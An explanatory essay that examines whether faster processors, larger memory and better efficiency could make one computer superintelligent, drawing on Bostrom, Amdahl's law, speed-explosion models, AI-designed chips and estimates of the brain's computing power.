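# Can Better Hardware Make a Single Computer Superintelligent? Processor Speed, Memory and Efficiency

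## What it means for better hardware to make one computer superintelligent

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. Proposed routes to superintelligence include better software, large groups of cooperating machines and enhanced human brains. Another is to give a single computer faster processors, more memory, and more computation per joule and per dollar.

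The proposal dates back to at least 1998, when Bostrom argued in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century. He began with hardware, estimating the brain's processing power and how long computers would take to match it, and then turned to software.

### Speed and quality

Bostrom's book separates several forms of superintelligence, and two of them matter for a single machine. A speed superintelligence, as Pablo, in *Speed superintelligence*, summarizes it for the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, can do what a typical human mind can do, only much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", in the words of Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*. (Bostrom's remaining form, collective superintelligence, consists of many smaller minds working together,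 and more computers are the natural way to get it.)

*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, compares improving a mind with improving at baking, where one baker learns to make the same cake faster and another learns to make better cakes. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would get through a 2,000-hour working year in two hours, which would be an enormous advantage. But speeding up a dog's mind a thousandfold would presumably not produce a physicist. The AI theorist Hutter (2012) similarly argues in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that humans are more intelligent than dogs, but not because they think faster.

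Bostrom would reply that the forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly, but each could eventually build the others. A fast enough mind could use its extra centuries to design a better one. This works only if the fast mind is already capable of designing one.

### What counts as one computer

It used to be easy to say what counts as one computer. According to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026), running a trained model in a data center usually took one chip before large language models. The weights of these models, the numbers a neural network learns, are now too large for any single chip, so manufacturers have built larger units. NVIDIA sells a rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, that links 72 accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks) with 36 ordinary processors, and describes it as "one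 rack-scale accelerator". Programs can treat the fast memory beside the accelerators and the ordinary memory beside the processors as a single pool.

Huawei (2025) calls its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which contains 8,192 accelerators, "a single logical machine". Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* reports that it fills 160 cabinets and takes up about 1,000 square meters of floor. If a system that large is one computer, then adding any amount of hardware counts as improving the computer, and asking what better hardware can do becomes the same as asking what more hardware can do. A narrower definition is more useful, in which an individual computer is one machine that runs one copy of a program on tightly linked chips, from a phone up to a server rack. This upper limit is a convention, and a rack is close to it.

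Hutter puts the contrast more clearly, as one between inward and outward growth. In inward growth, a fixed amount of matter becomes an ever more efficient computer, until it reaches "computronium", the best computer that physics allows per unit of matter. In outward growth, more and more matter is turned into computers of fixed efficiency. Improving the individual computer is inward growth. As Hutter observed, actual progress has combined the two. The NVIDIA rack is an example, since its chips are better than their predecessors and it contains 72 of them.

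Making a computer more powerful does not necessarily make any single mind running on it smarter. If a machine becomes ten times as powerful, its owner can run one program ten times as fast or ten copies at the old speed. Hutter notes that if all the extra computation goes into adding minds, no individual mind speeds up.

### Processor speed, memory and efficiency

"Processor speed" can mean three things. Clock rate is the number of times a chip ticks per second. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* quotes a passage from Bostrom's book in which a microprocessor runs at about two billion ticks per second. Serial speed is how quickly a machine completes steps that must follow one another. Throughput is the total work done per second, including work done in parallel, and is usually measured in floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) per second, or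 FLOP/s.

Throughput is by far the easiest to raise, because a designer can add more circuits side by side, but on some tasks it is a poor substitute for serial speed. In an example from the notes in *Superintelligence 5*, a person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once find it only a bit sooner than one person would.

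Throughput figures also depend on the precision of the numbers being processed. According to NVIDIA's specifications, one Rubin chip performs 35 quadrillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers and 4 quadrillion on 16-bit numbers, but only 33 trillion on the 64-bit numbers that scientific simulations often need, about a thousandth of the 4-bit rate. Anyone comparing an old FLOP/s figure with a new one therefore has to check the precision used for each.

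A memory's capacity is how many bytes it can hold within quick reach of the processor, and its bandwidth is how many bytes per second can move between it and the processor. No existing memory is best at both, so computers use several levels of memory, each larger and slower than the one above. In the table below, the on-chip figures are for a Groq accelerator and come from Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. The other figures are ballpark values from Ma and Patterson. The last column is capacity divided by bandwidth.

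| Level | Example | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read all of it once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip memory | One Groq chip | 0.23 GB | 80,000 GB/s | 3 millionths of a second |
| High-bandwidth memory | One HBM4 stack, placed beside the processor | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 0.03 seconds |
| Ordinary memory | One DDR5 module | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 1.3 seconds |
| Disk | One flash card | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s | 17 minutes |

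For a program that rarely needs most of its data, the bottom row is fine. Language models are not like that.

Efficiency also has three senses. Energy efficiency is operations per joule. Patel and Singh put the energy needed to fetch 64 bits from memory outside the chip at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, against a few picojoules for an arithmetic step on the chip, so most of the energy goes into moving data. Price-performance is operations per second per dollar. Algorithmic efficiency is a property of software, and measures how little computation a program needs to reach a given result. It is included here mainly because people confuse it with the other two, since a fall in the cost of an answer can come from a better chip or a better program.

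### How a language model uses the machine

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three-quarters of an English word. Running one goes roughly like this:

1. The machine loads the weights into its fast memory.
2. It processes the user's whole prompt in one parallel pass. Arithmetic is usually the bottleneck here.
3. It reads weights from memory, combines them with what it has computed about the text so far, and produces one token.
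4. It adds an entry for that token to the KV cache, a stored record of earlier tokens, and goes back to step 3. Each pass rereads the cache as well as the weights.

The loop between steps 3 and 4 is serial because every token depends on the ones before it. The loop also does very little arithmetic for each byte it reads. Chips can calculate faster than memory can supply them with data, and engineers call this growing gap the memory wall. It limits language models because the arithmetic circuits sit idle until data arrives, so memory bandwidth largely determines how many tokens per second one machine can generate.

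The 70 billion weights of Llama 3 70B take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, by Patel and Singh's figures. The KV cache adds about a third of a megabyte per token, which comes to 1.3 gigabytes for a text of some 4,000 tokens and 43 gigabytes for one of 128,000. Algorithmic efficiency can shrink the cache a good deal without a new chip. At 128,000 tokens, the small Llama 2 model, with 7 billion weights, would need a 69-gigabyte cache, while its slightly larger successor needs 17 gigabytes because groups of its internal components share cache entries.

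A current example is Kimi K3, one of the largest openly available models, which has 2.8 trillion weights and comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the model consists partly of 896 specialized blocks called experts and uses only 16 of them for any one token. This cuts the reading and arithmetic per token but not the memory needed, since all 896 experts must stay available. At 4 bits each, the weights fill about 1.4 terabytes, nearly five times the fast memory of a Rubin chip. vLLM's setup guide, *Kimi K3*, therefore specifies at least eight of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, the generation before Rubin. The cloud company CoreWeave also uses eight per copy and fits up to nine copies into a 72-chip rack.

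Training a model takes far more chips than running one copy of it. Developers spread the work of adjusting the weights, over trillions of tokens of text, across many thousands of chips. Amazon's Project Rainier, a cluster that trains and serves Anthropic's Claude models, has roughly 500,000 chips by Patel and Singh's account, though not all of them work on one training run, since the cluster also serves users. A copy running on eight chips uses a tiny fraction of that hardware. A single computer might therefore be big enough to run a superintelligence but far too small to have trained it, so the claim that "a single computer became superintelligent" could be true only of where the system runs.

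### How each improvement is supposed to help

A faster processor lets a program do more thinking per hour. Reasoning models, for example, write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, so a machine that writes tokens twice as fast can work through twice as many steps before a deadline. Many slower machines cannot always match one fast machine, because many of the most useful algorithms are hard to split into parallel parts, as Bostrom points out in the excerpt from AI Impacts. If the program can already do everything a human mind can, enough speed makes it a speed superintelligence by definition. Otherwise, extra speed helps only as far as longer thinking makes up for what the program lacks. Some theorists also propose a feedback loop, called the speed explosion, in which faster machines design still faster machines in ever shorter cycles.

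Larger memory lets a machine hold more knowledge, mostly in its weights, and consider more at once. The amount of text a model can consider at once is its context window, which for Kimi K3 goes up to a million tokens, or around eight ordinary novels. Human working memory holds four or five chunks of information. Bostrom warns against comparing that figure directly with a computer's memory, but still expects machines with larger working memories to grasp relationships that people can only work out laboriously. Of the possible hardware improvements, larger memory therefore has the best claim to make a machine's thinking better and not just faster. The hardware may be coming. Ma and Patterson describe stacks of flash memory with about ten times the capacity of today's high-bandwidth stacks and the same reading speed. Because flash wears out with repeated writing, these stacks would suit the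 weights, which stay fixed while a model runs, but not the KV cache, which changes constantly. The extra memory adds knowledge only if someone trains a larger model to fill it, and that training takes a cluster of computers.

Better efficiency fits more speed and memory into one machine. A rack can shed only so much heat, so halving the energy per operation roughly doubles the operations it can perform. Moving data takes so much energy that the savings often come from shortening the distance it travels. Ma and Patterson estimate that putting the computing circuits into the bottom layer of a memory stack would cut power two- to threefold at the same bandwidth. Price also matters, because it determines whether anyone builds the machine at all. But efficiency adds no new ability, and cheap, cool chips are just as attractive to someone who wants a hundred thousand more of them. A gain in efficiency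 can therefore do more to increase the number of chips in use than to improve any one computer.

The evidence is indirect, and each kind has a different limitation. Theorists can work out what would follow if a program made good use of unlimited speed or memory, but not whether a real program would. Comparisons with the brain suggest, within wide margins, how much computation human-level thought requires. Hardware records give past rates of improvement and physical calculations give upper limits, but neither measures intelligence. Experiments provide the most direct evidence, because researchers can hold a program fixed, give it more time or memory and measure how its score changes, but they cover only tasks much narrower than "virtually all domains". Studies that separate hardware from software can estimate how much of past progress came from better machines, but this is hard because the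 two improved together. Forecasts add informed judgment about the future, but they are only as good as the forecasters' assumptions about everything else.

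## Arguments from theory about faster and larger computers

Theorists usually start with a program that already thinks about as well as a person and ask what it would gain from a better computer. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, imagines a digital mind running on the minimum hardware needed to match a human brain's processing power and memory, and counts any hardware beyond that as an advantage. People can't gain a similar advantage because they can't drastically upgrade their brains.

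Sotala lists three hardware advantages: greater serial power, greater parallel power and larger memory. The case for serial power is the simplest, because even small leads add up. Over a year, a mind that runs 10% faster gains the equivalent of more than an extra month. Sotala expects the faster mind to outcompete any rival with equal skills and resources. Because this comparison assumes equal skills, it doesn't show whether speed can make up for weaker ones.

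The lead could be far larger than 10%. A transistor can switch billions of times per second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times per second. Even if it took a thousand switches in a row to do the work of one neural spike, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person, according to *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. The estimate assumes that the machine's designers already know which computations to run. It also assumes that transistor speed is the limit, but processors running today's language models spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

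### Splitting the work

Most recent gains in computing power have been parallel, as Sotala acknowledges, and they speed up a mind only if its work can be split. Amdahl's law gives the size of the gain. If a fraction f of a job can be split among n processors, the job runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Suppose a job takes one processor an hour, and 57 minutes of that work (95%) can be split among several processors. Ten processors finish the job in 8.7 minutes, about 7 times as fast. A hundred processors are about 17 times as fast, and a thousand are 19.6 times as fast. The other 3 minutes of work cannot be split, so the speedup stays below 20 times however many processors are added. A larger speedup requires a faster processor for those 3 minutes or a different program.

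Amdahl, the IBM engineer the law is named after, was defending the single computer. Amdahl (1967) complained that for over a decade "prophets" had declared it finished and called for many connected machines instead. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in real workloads were housekeeping, such as managing data, and that this part seemed to be sequential. Even if programmers cut it to a half or a third of that, it would limit the speedup from parallel processing to five to seven times. Amdahl also compared costs. By a rule of thumb of the time, performance rose with the square of cost, so one machine with twice the hardware should run four times as fast. Two processors sharing a memory needed 2.2 times the hardware and ran only 1.8 times as fast. He admitted that it was difficult to know how to use the extra hardware in a single machine. By the mid-2000s chipmakers were struggling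 with this problem and began putting several processors on each chip.

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, replied with results from Sandia National Laboratories, where a machine with 1,024 processors had run three physics simulations 1,016 to 1,021 times as fast as a single processor would. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed problem size. Scientists with a bigger machine usually want to solve a bigger problem, such as one with a finer grid or more time steps, and most of the extra work can be divided among processors. If the thousand-processor machine runs for an hour, with 3 minutes of serial work and 57 minutes of parallel work, one processor would need 3 minutes plus 57,000 minutes, or about 950 hours, to do the same work.

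Both calculations are right. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* explains that people often confuse two different serial percentages. In Gustafson's larger problem, the 3 serial minutes are 5% of the running time on the big machine but only about 0.005% on a single processor. Amdahl's formula also gives 950 when it uses the smaller percentage.

A faster mind reaches a conclusion sooner, while a larger one can take more into account along the way. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, describes speed as limited by the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. Adding up a million numbers has a short critical path, because enough processors can add pairs of numbers at the same time, then pairs of those sums, and reach the total after 20 rounds. Predicting how three bodies move under each other's gravity has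 a long one, because each moment has to be calculated from the previous moment. Writing with a language model falls in between, because the arithmetic for each token can be split well among processors, but the tokens are produced one after another.

Sotala suggests that even where extra processors can't make a mind faster, adding processors and memory might give it something like a larger working memory. The mind could then pursue more trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations in each decision. As evidence, Sotala cites correlations between brain size and intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. I would not put much weight on these correlations as evidence about computers, because evolution could reorganize brains as they became larger, whereas adding memory to a computer doesn't change the program it runs.

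In an afterthought to *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) argued for one large machine over many small ones, writing that "two experts in the same head" are better than two in the same room. Two scientists have to communicate in words, but the parts of one machine can share everything in full detail. He therefore expected a machine with n times the capacity to produce much more than n times as much science. But he offered no measurement, and sharing everything takes a lot of energy on real hardware, where moving data already accounts for most of the energy used.

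### The speed explosion

The main part of Solomonoff's essay contains an early mathematical model of computers speeding up their own improvement. It has two equations:

dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x is how much computing power a dollar buys. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers, and A is a constant chosen so that a community of fixed size doubles x every four years. As computing gets cheaper, the same money buys more researchers, who make computing cheaper at a faster rate. With any spending, c becomes infinite in a finite time. Solomonoff guessed that the process could start around 2025, when he expected 10,000 machines with the power of a human brain to cost $100 million. At $10 million a year, c would become infinite in about 11 years. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations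 break down, but still thought hundredfold growth very likely in that time.

Solomonoff's model increases the number of researchers but not their speed, so it is about adding computers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on AI risk, proposed the version with faster thinkers on the Extropians mailing list in November 1996. He argued that once AI systems do the research, "Computer power doubles every two *subjective* years", meaning years as the designers experience them. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... never exceeds four, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

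The philosopher David Chalmers brought the argument to a wider academic audience in *The Singularity* (2010). He distinguishes the speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, and points out that either could happen without the other. They could also happen together. If each generation were twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last, both speed and intelligence would pass any finite level within four years. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinite speed and intelligence, but thinks both could still go far beyond human levels.

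The economist Robin Hanson replied on the mailing list that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for the two subjective years. Another member, William Kitchen, answered that speed would be enough once machines matched human intelligence, but agreed that the two years were doubtful. Engineers already used computers to simulate circuits and lay out chips, and there were more engineers than before, so the historical doubling time reflected some feedback rather than a fixed amount of human thought. Kitchen expected AI designers to shorten the doubling time, perhaps to a new constant value. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing the argument from hardware trends.

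Building the chips also takes time, which Sotala mentions as a possible bottleneck. Suppose that the first two-year cycle consists of 1.5 years of thinking and half a year of building, and that faster designers shorten only the thinking. Each later cycle would then still take at least half a year.

| Doubling | Length if everything speeds up | Total time so far | Length if building takes half a year | Total time so far |
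|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 1.25 years | 3.25 years |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 years | 10.5 months | 4.1 years |
| 5th | 6.5 weeks | 3.9 years | 7.1 months | 5.4 years |
| 10th | 1.4 days | just under 4 years | just over 6 months | 8 years |
| 20th | 2 minutes | just under 4 years | just over 6 months | 13 years |

Amdahl's law applies here too. Only three quarters of the original two-year cycle can speed up, so the cycle can become at most four times shorter. Because building the chips still takes half a year, computer speed doesn't become infinite in a finite time. The feedback still matters, since computers would eventually double in speed about twice a year. After ten years they would be about 16,000 times as fast, compared with 32 times under steady two-year doubling. Faster designers might also find ways to build chips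 sooner, which would lower the half-year minimum, though a factory's physical processes don't speed up just because the designers think faster.

The example also assumes that a chip with twice the power makes its designers think twice as fast. If the extra power comes from parallel processing, there might instead be more designers, or they might consider more at once, and Solomonoff's model would apply again.

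### Harder chips and artificial chip designers

Solomonoff's second equation assumes that a research community of constant size keeps improving computers by the same percentage each year. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* using Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing the total research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the wages of skilled workers. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while they took chip density to grow at a steady rate of about 35% a year, so research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year. The exact figure depends on which spending is counted, but productivity fell eightfold even by the most conservative measure.

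This would slow the speed explosion but not stop it. There were about 21 doublings in that period, so on average each took roughly 14% more research effort than the one before. Designers who run twice as fast after each doubling would still finish the next one sooner. Yudkowsky's series would still converge, in about 4.7 years instead of four. The cycles would stop getting shorter only if each doubling took at least twice as much work as the last.

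Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) make a similar calculation in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, written for the research group Forethought. They define r as the number of times research output doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. Their starting estimate of r for chip technology is about 5, with output measured in computation per dollar. Dividing the figures from Bloom and colleagues, 35% by 6.8%, also gives about 5.

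Their next adjustments are rougher. They reduce r to 3, assuming that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research. They then double it to 6, because better chips also let developers train more capable models, and lower it to perhaps 4, because the easiest improvements have already been made. After reducing it further because current technology is approaching its limits, they still expect r to be comfortably above 1. Leaving aside obstacles such as regulation, they estimate a very roughly 65% chance that feedback through chip technology alone could sustain accelerating progress.

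That 65% is not the chance that one computer becomes superintelligent. Davidson and colleagues treat chip technology as design work and analyze production separately, so this part of the estimate leaves out the time needed to turn a design into a working chip. The step from 3 to 6 depends on training better models, which requires a cluster. Developers can also use cheaper computation to run more AI researchers just as easily as to run faster ones.

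AI systems have started to design processors. Kundu reports in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that Design Conductor, a system from the startup Verkor.io, designed a complete processor core in 12 hours, starting from a specification and ending with the layout file that a factory works from. The specification was only 219 words long, according to Luke James at Tom's Hardware. Some of the site's readers doubted that such a simple core would be as fast as the old Intel processor it was compared with.

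In August 2026 Architect Labs announced an accelerator called Redwood. Two people wrote the specification, and the company's AI system designed and verified the chip in under two weeks. For now Redwood runs on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to act as other chips. Peddie (2026) calls the project "a prototype and a projection" in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*.

The most ambitious design is Frostbite, a new processor architecture from November 2026. In tests done before any physical chip existed, it delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional core, according to *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026). *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that humans chose the 25 test programs and let the AI agents tune their designs on ten of them.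 On the other 15, Frostbite still delivered 3.83 times the simple core's performance per watt. However, a simple core is easy to beat, and a chip with better performance per watt is not necessarily faster.

Established chipmakers are adopting such tools too. Electronics360's *ChipAgents garners 120 chip deployments for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that more than 120 semiconductor companies, including MediaTek and Micron, use one startup's design agents. Synopsys, a large supplier of design software, has announced a platform with seven specialized agents and plans a general release by the end of 2026, according to Downing's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (2026).

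This evidence suggests that the design stage could be shortened a great deal, at least for small designs, but it tells us much less about the manufacturing stage. A speed explosion would require an AI system to design a chip, a factory to make it, and the same system to then run faster on it and design the next one. The reports on VerCore (Verkor's core), Redwood and Frostbite cover only the first step.

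### When speed becomes intelligence

Even if chips get faster, Hanson's other objection remains. Hutter develops it with a thought experiment about an agent and its environment. If both speed up equally, the agent makes the same decisions in the same order and gets the same results. Nobody could detect the speedup without an outside clock.

A real computer would speed up while the world around it kept its usual pace. Hutter agrees that this should help, because the agent can think longer about each observation and before each outside deadline. But it also receives less new information per hour of thought, and there may be a limit to how much anyone can work out from limited data. Sandberg adds that a very fast sensor collects so little light or sound per reading that noise can hide the signal, and that machinery responds slowly compared with a fast controller. For a mind running at 1,000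 times human speed, a 12-hour laboratory test would mean 500 days of waiting. It could spend that time on mathematics, which needs little new data.

A milder version of the objection comes from history. A contributor to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* pointed out that human progress sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years without any change in the cycle speed of the processors, which in this case are human brains. So progress can accelerate without faster thinking, although that doesn't show what faster thinking would add.

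Hutter also argues that intelligence may have a ceiling. There is one in tic-tac-toe, which has perfect strategies that are easy to learn, so a player a million times faster cannot do better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to examine every possible continuation to the end of the game, but no feasible computer could finish the search. A faster chess computer can therefore keep improving, by ever smaller amounts, but cannot surpass perfect play. Hutter notes that the right choice of scale can make this look like an explosion. If I is a player's intelligence, with perfect play at 1, then 1/(1 − I) goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000 as I goes from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, even though the play barely changes.

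Hutter defines intelligence in general as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, a definition he developed with Shane Legg. He and Legg turn it into a score between 0 and 1 by averaging an agent's expected performance over all the environments it might face, with more weight on simpler ones. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but better programs on better computers can get closer to it.

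At face value, a maximum score rules out unlimited growth in intelligence but not superintelligence, which only has to be far better than people. Whether there is room for that depends on how far humans are below the maximum, which the theory doesn't specify. Hutter doubts that we are close to it but can't rule it out. He adds that even a tiny advantage near the maximum might decide who wins a competition.

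Hutter's most important concession is that many AI programs make better decisions with more computation. Computer scientists call these programs anytime algorithms because they can give an answer at any time and improve it if they keep running. With unlimited computation, some find the best possible answer to simple, well-defined problems, usually in search and planning. On more realistic problems, which usually involve learning, they tend to stop improving before they reach the best answer.

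*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarizes Walsh's example of a fast-thinking dog that still never beats a decent human at chess. The dog has no algorithm for turning extra time into better play. The same speedup would help a chess program a great deal, because the program would use the extra time to search deeper. Whether speed becomes intelligence therefore depends on the software, and the dog example is weak evidence about a program that can already reason at a human level.

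### Exponentially hard problems

Faster machines help little with some problems, even when the program wastes no steps. Suppose a planner has to make 50 yes-or-no choices that together meet a long list of conditions, and the only method is to try every combination. There are 2^50 combinations, about a million billion, and a machine that checks a billion per second needs 13 days. Each extra choice doubles the work. In the same 13 days, a machine 1,000 times as fast could handle only 60 choices, and one a million times as fast could handle 70.

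By contrast, when the work grows with the square of a problem's size, a machine 1,000 times as fast can handle problems about 32 times as large. Chess behaves more like the planner's problem. If each position allows about 30 moves, looking one move further ahead multiplies the work of a complete search by 30, so a thousandfold speedup lets the search look only about two moves further.

The usual reply is that nobody needs to try every combination. Sandberg's example is 3-SAT, a standard version of the planner's problem in which each condition involves three of the choices. Theorists do not expect to find a method that solves every case efficiently. Yet engineers routinely use 3-SAT programs to design circuits and prove theorems, because these programs exploit patterns in the cases that come up in practice. They fail on some cases, which is acceptable for most purposes. A superintelligence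 would likewise need only much better answers than people can find to the same hard problems, not perfect ones.

I find this reply convincing as a defense of superintelligence, but less so as a defense of the hardware route, because the shortcuts come from better algorithms. Sandberg mentions the fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies in about N log N steps instead of about N². For a million data points, that is roughly 50,000 times fewer steps on any computer. Faster hardware helps researchers find such methods by letting them test more ideas, but they still have to come up with those ideas.

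Theorists can prove that speed adds nothing to perfect play, or show how slowly a brute-force search benefits from a faster machine. Most of what we would want a superintelligence to do, such as developing a drug or running a company, falls between these extremes. Sandberg points out that real-world problems are rarely specified well enough to estimate how far today's algorithms are from the best possible ones. Without that estimate, we have to run a program on a computer ten times as fast to find out how much better it would do.

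## Comparisons of computers with the human brain

Researchers often use the brain to estimate how much hardware human-level thinking needs. The brain has a volume of about a liter and a half and runs on roughly 20 watts. A computer that matched the brain's resources would have enough hardware to think as well as a person.

### Speed

In the book excerpt from AI Impacts, Bostrom puts a neuron's peak speed at about 200 Hz (firings per second), ten million times slower than a 2 GHz microprocessor. Signals travel along axons, the fibers that carry a neuron's output, at no more than 120 meters per second, while light travels at 300 million meters per second. If any two parts of a brain must be able to exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds, the brain can be at most about 60 centimeters across. An electronic system under the same limit could be 1,500 kilometers across, the size of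 a dwarf planet.

A processor's clock tick and a neuron's firing involve very different amounts of work, so ticking ten million times as often as a neuron fires doesn't show that a computer thinks ten million times as fast as a person. A processor core does a handful of operations per tick, while a typical neuron combines the signals that arrive through its 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, the junctions between neurons, before it fires.

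The steps of an AI program can also be much longer than a clock tick. NVIDIA's Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of fast memory and reads it at 19.2 terabytes per second, so a program that reads all of this memory at every step can take only about 67 steps per second. Bostrom estimates that anything the brain does in under a second takes at most about a hundred sequential steps. By this measure, the chip and the brain are about equally fast. The ratio of clock speeds matters more for long sequences of small steps on little data, such as long division, where computers surpassed people long ago.

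### Counting the brain's operations

Throughput is harder to compare because the brain doesn't do arithmetic on floating-point numbers. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out that neurons are noisy, and that the exact timing of their signals and the chemicals around them can matter. Any figure in FLOP/s for the brain is therefore an estimate of equivalent computing power. For its figure, the paper relies on *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy that draws on conversations with more than 30 experts.

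Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge out of bricks when you know of only one existing bridge. If that bridge is made of brick, counting its bricks tells you how many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. If it is made of steel, it isn't clear what number of bricks would be "equivalent" to it. So Carlsmith asks only how many FLOP/s would be enough for every cognitive task the brain performs, given the right software and enough memory.

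The most common method is to count signals. Carlsmith's version goes like this:

1. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (100 trillion to a quadrillion).
2. Each receives a spike, the electrical pulse of a firing neuron, 0.1 to 1 times per second on average. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second.
3. Each spike takes 1 to 100 FLOPs to model, so the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

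One FLOP is enough if a spike only raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which takes a single addition. The higher figure allows for complications. Computing when each neuron fires adds a similar amount, since 10^11 neurons at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s each need between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

In a 1998 paper, Bostrom used the same method and got 10^17, from 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, though the product is actually 2.5 × 10^17. His estimate differs from Carlsmith's mainly in the firing rate. Recordings can overstate the average rate because they tend to pick up the most active neurons, and firing also uses energy, which limits the rate. In a 2003 study that Carlsmith cites, Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes,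 and that 13 would use more than the whole body. At one spike per second, Bostrom's estimate falls to 2.5 × 10^15.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) has the same problem. It estimates the brain's computation at 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s by assuming that neurons fire 1,000 to 2,000 times per second, the most their recovery time allows, but a living brain does not have enough energy for its neurons to fire that often.

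Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started from the retina, whose job computers could already partly do. A retina detects about a million edges and movements ten times per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching a retina takes about a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 10^14 instructions per second.

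In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of the longer report, Carlsmith (2020) objects that the retina does much more than this, including anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output in more detail need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Scaling that up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, depending partly on whether one scales by mass, neurons, synapses or energy. A similar calculation based on an image classifier and the visual cortex gives 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but it relies on guesses that Carlsmith calls "very made-up".

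Physics offers something closer to an upper limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore rewrite at most 6.7 × 10^21 bits per second, according to *Necessary conditions for a self-reading loop* (2026). Carlsmith doubts that matching the brain takes more FLOP/s than this kind of limit suggests. The limit isn't strict, however, because a computation can in theory avoid erasing most of its bits.

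Carlsmith also reports two estimates based on communication, which disagree. AI Impacts compared spikes crossing synapses with the traffic inside supercomputers and estimated 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. A looser comparison with a single GPU, by Open Philanthropy adviser Paul Christiano, suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

In a 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a particular brain in software. The requirement depends on the level of detail. Modeling whole populations of neurons takes 10^15 FLOP/s, modeling individual spiking neurons takes 10^18, and tracking single molecules takes 10^43. Most attendees at a workshop on the subject expected the necessary level to require between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. Because an emulation copies the brain part by part, it can need far more computing power than an AI system would.

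Recent work hasn't narrowed the range. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 10^16 FLOP/s and notes that the literature runs from 10^15 to 10^17.

| Estimate | Year | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1998 | Scale up the retina | 10^14 |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Count signals through synapses | 10^17 as an upper bound |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Emulate a brain at a chosen level of detail | 10^15 to 10^43 |
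| Carlsmith | 2020 | Combine four methods | 10^15 is more likely than not enough; less than a 10% chance that it takes over 10^21 |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | 2025 | Assume maximum firing rates | 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 2026 | Count synaptic events | 10^16 |

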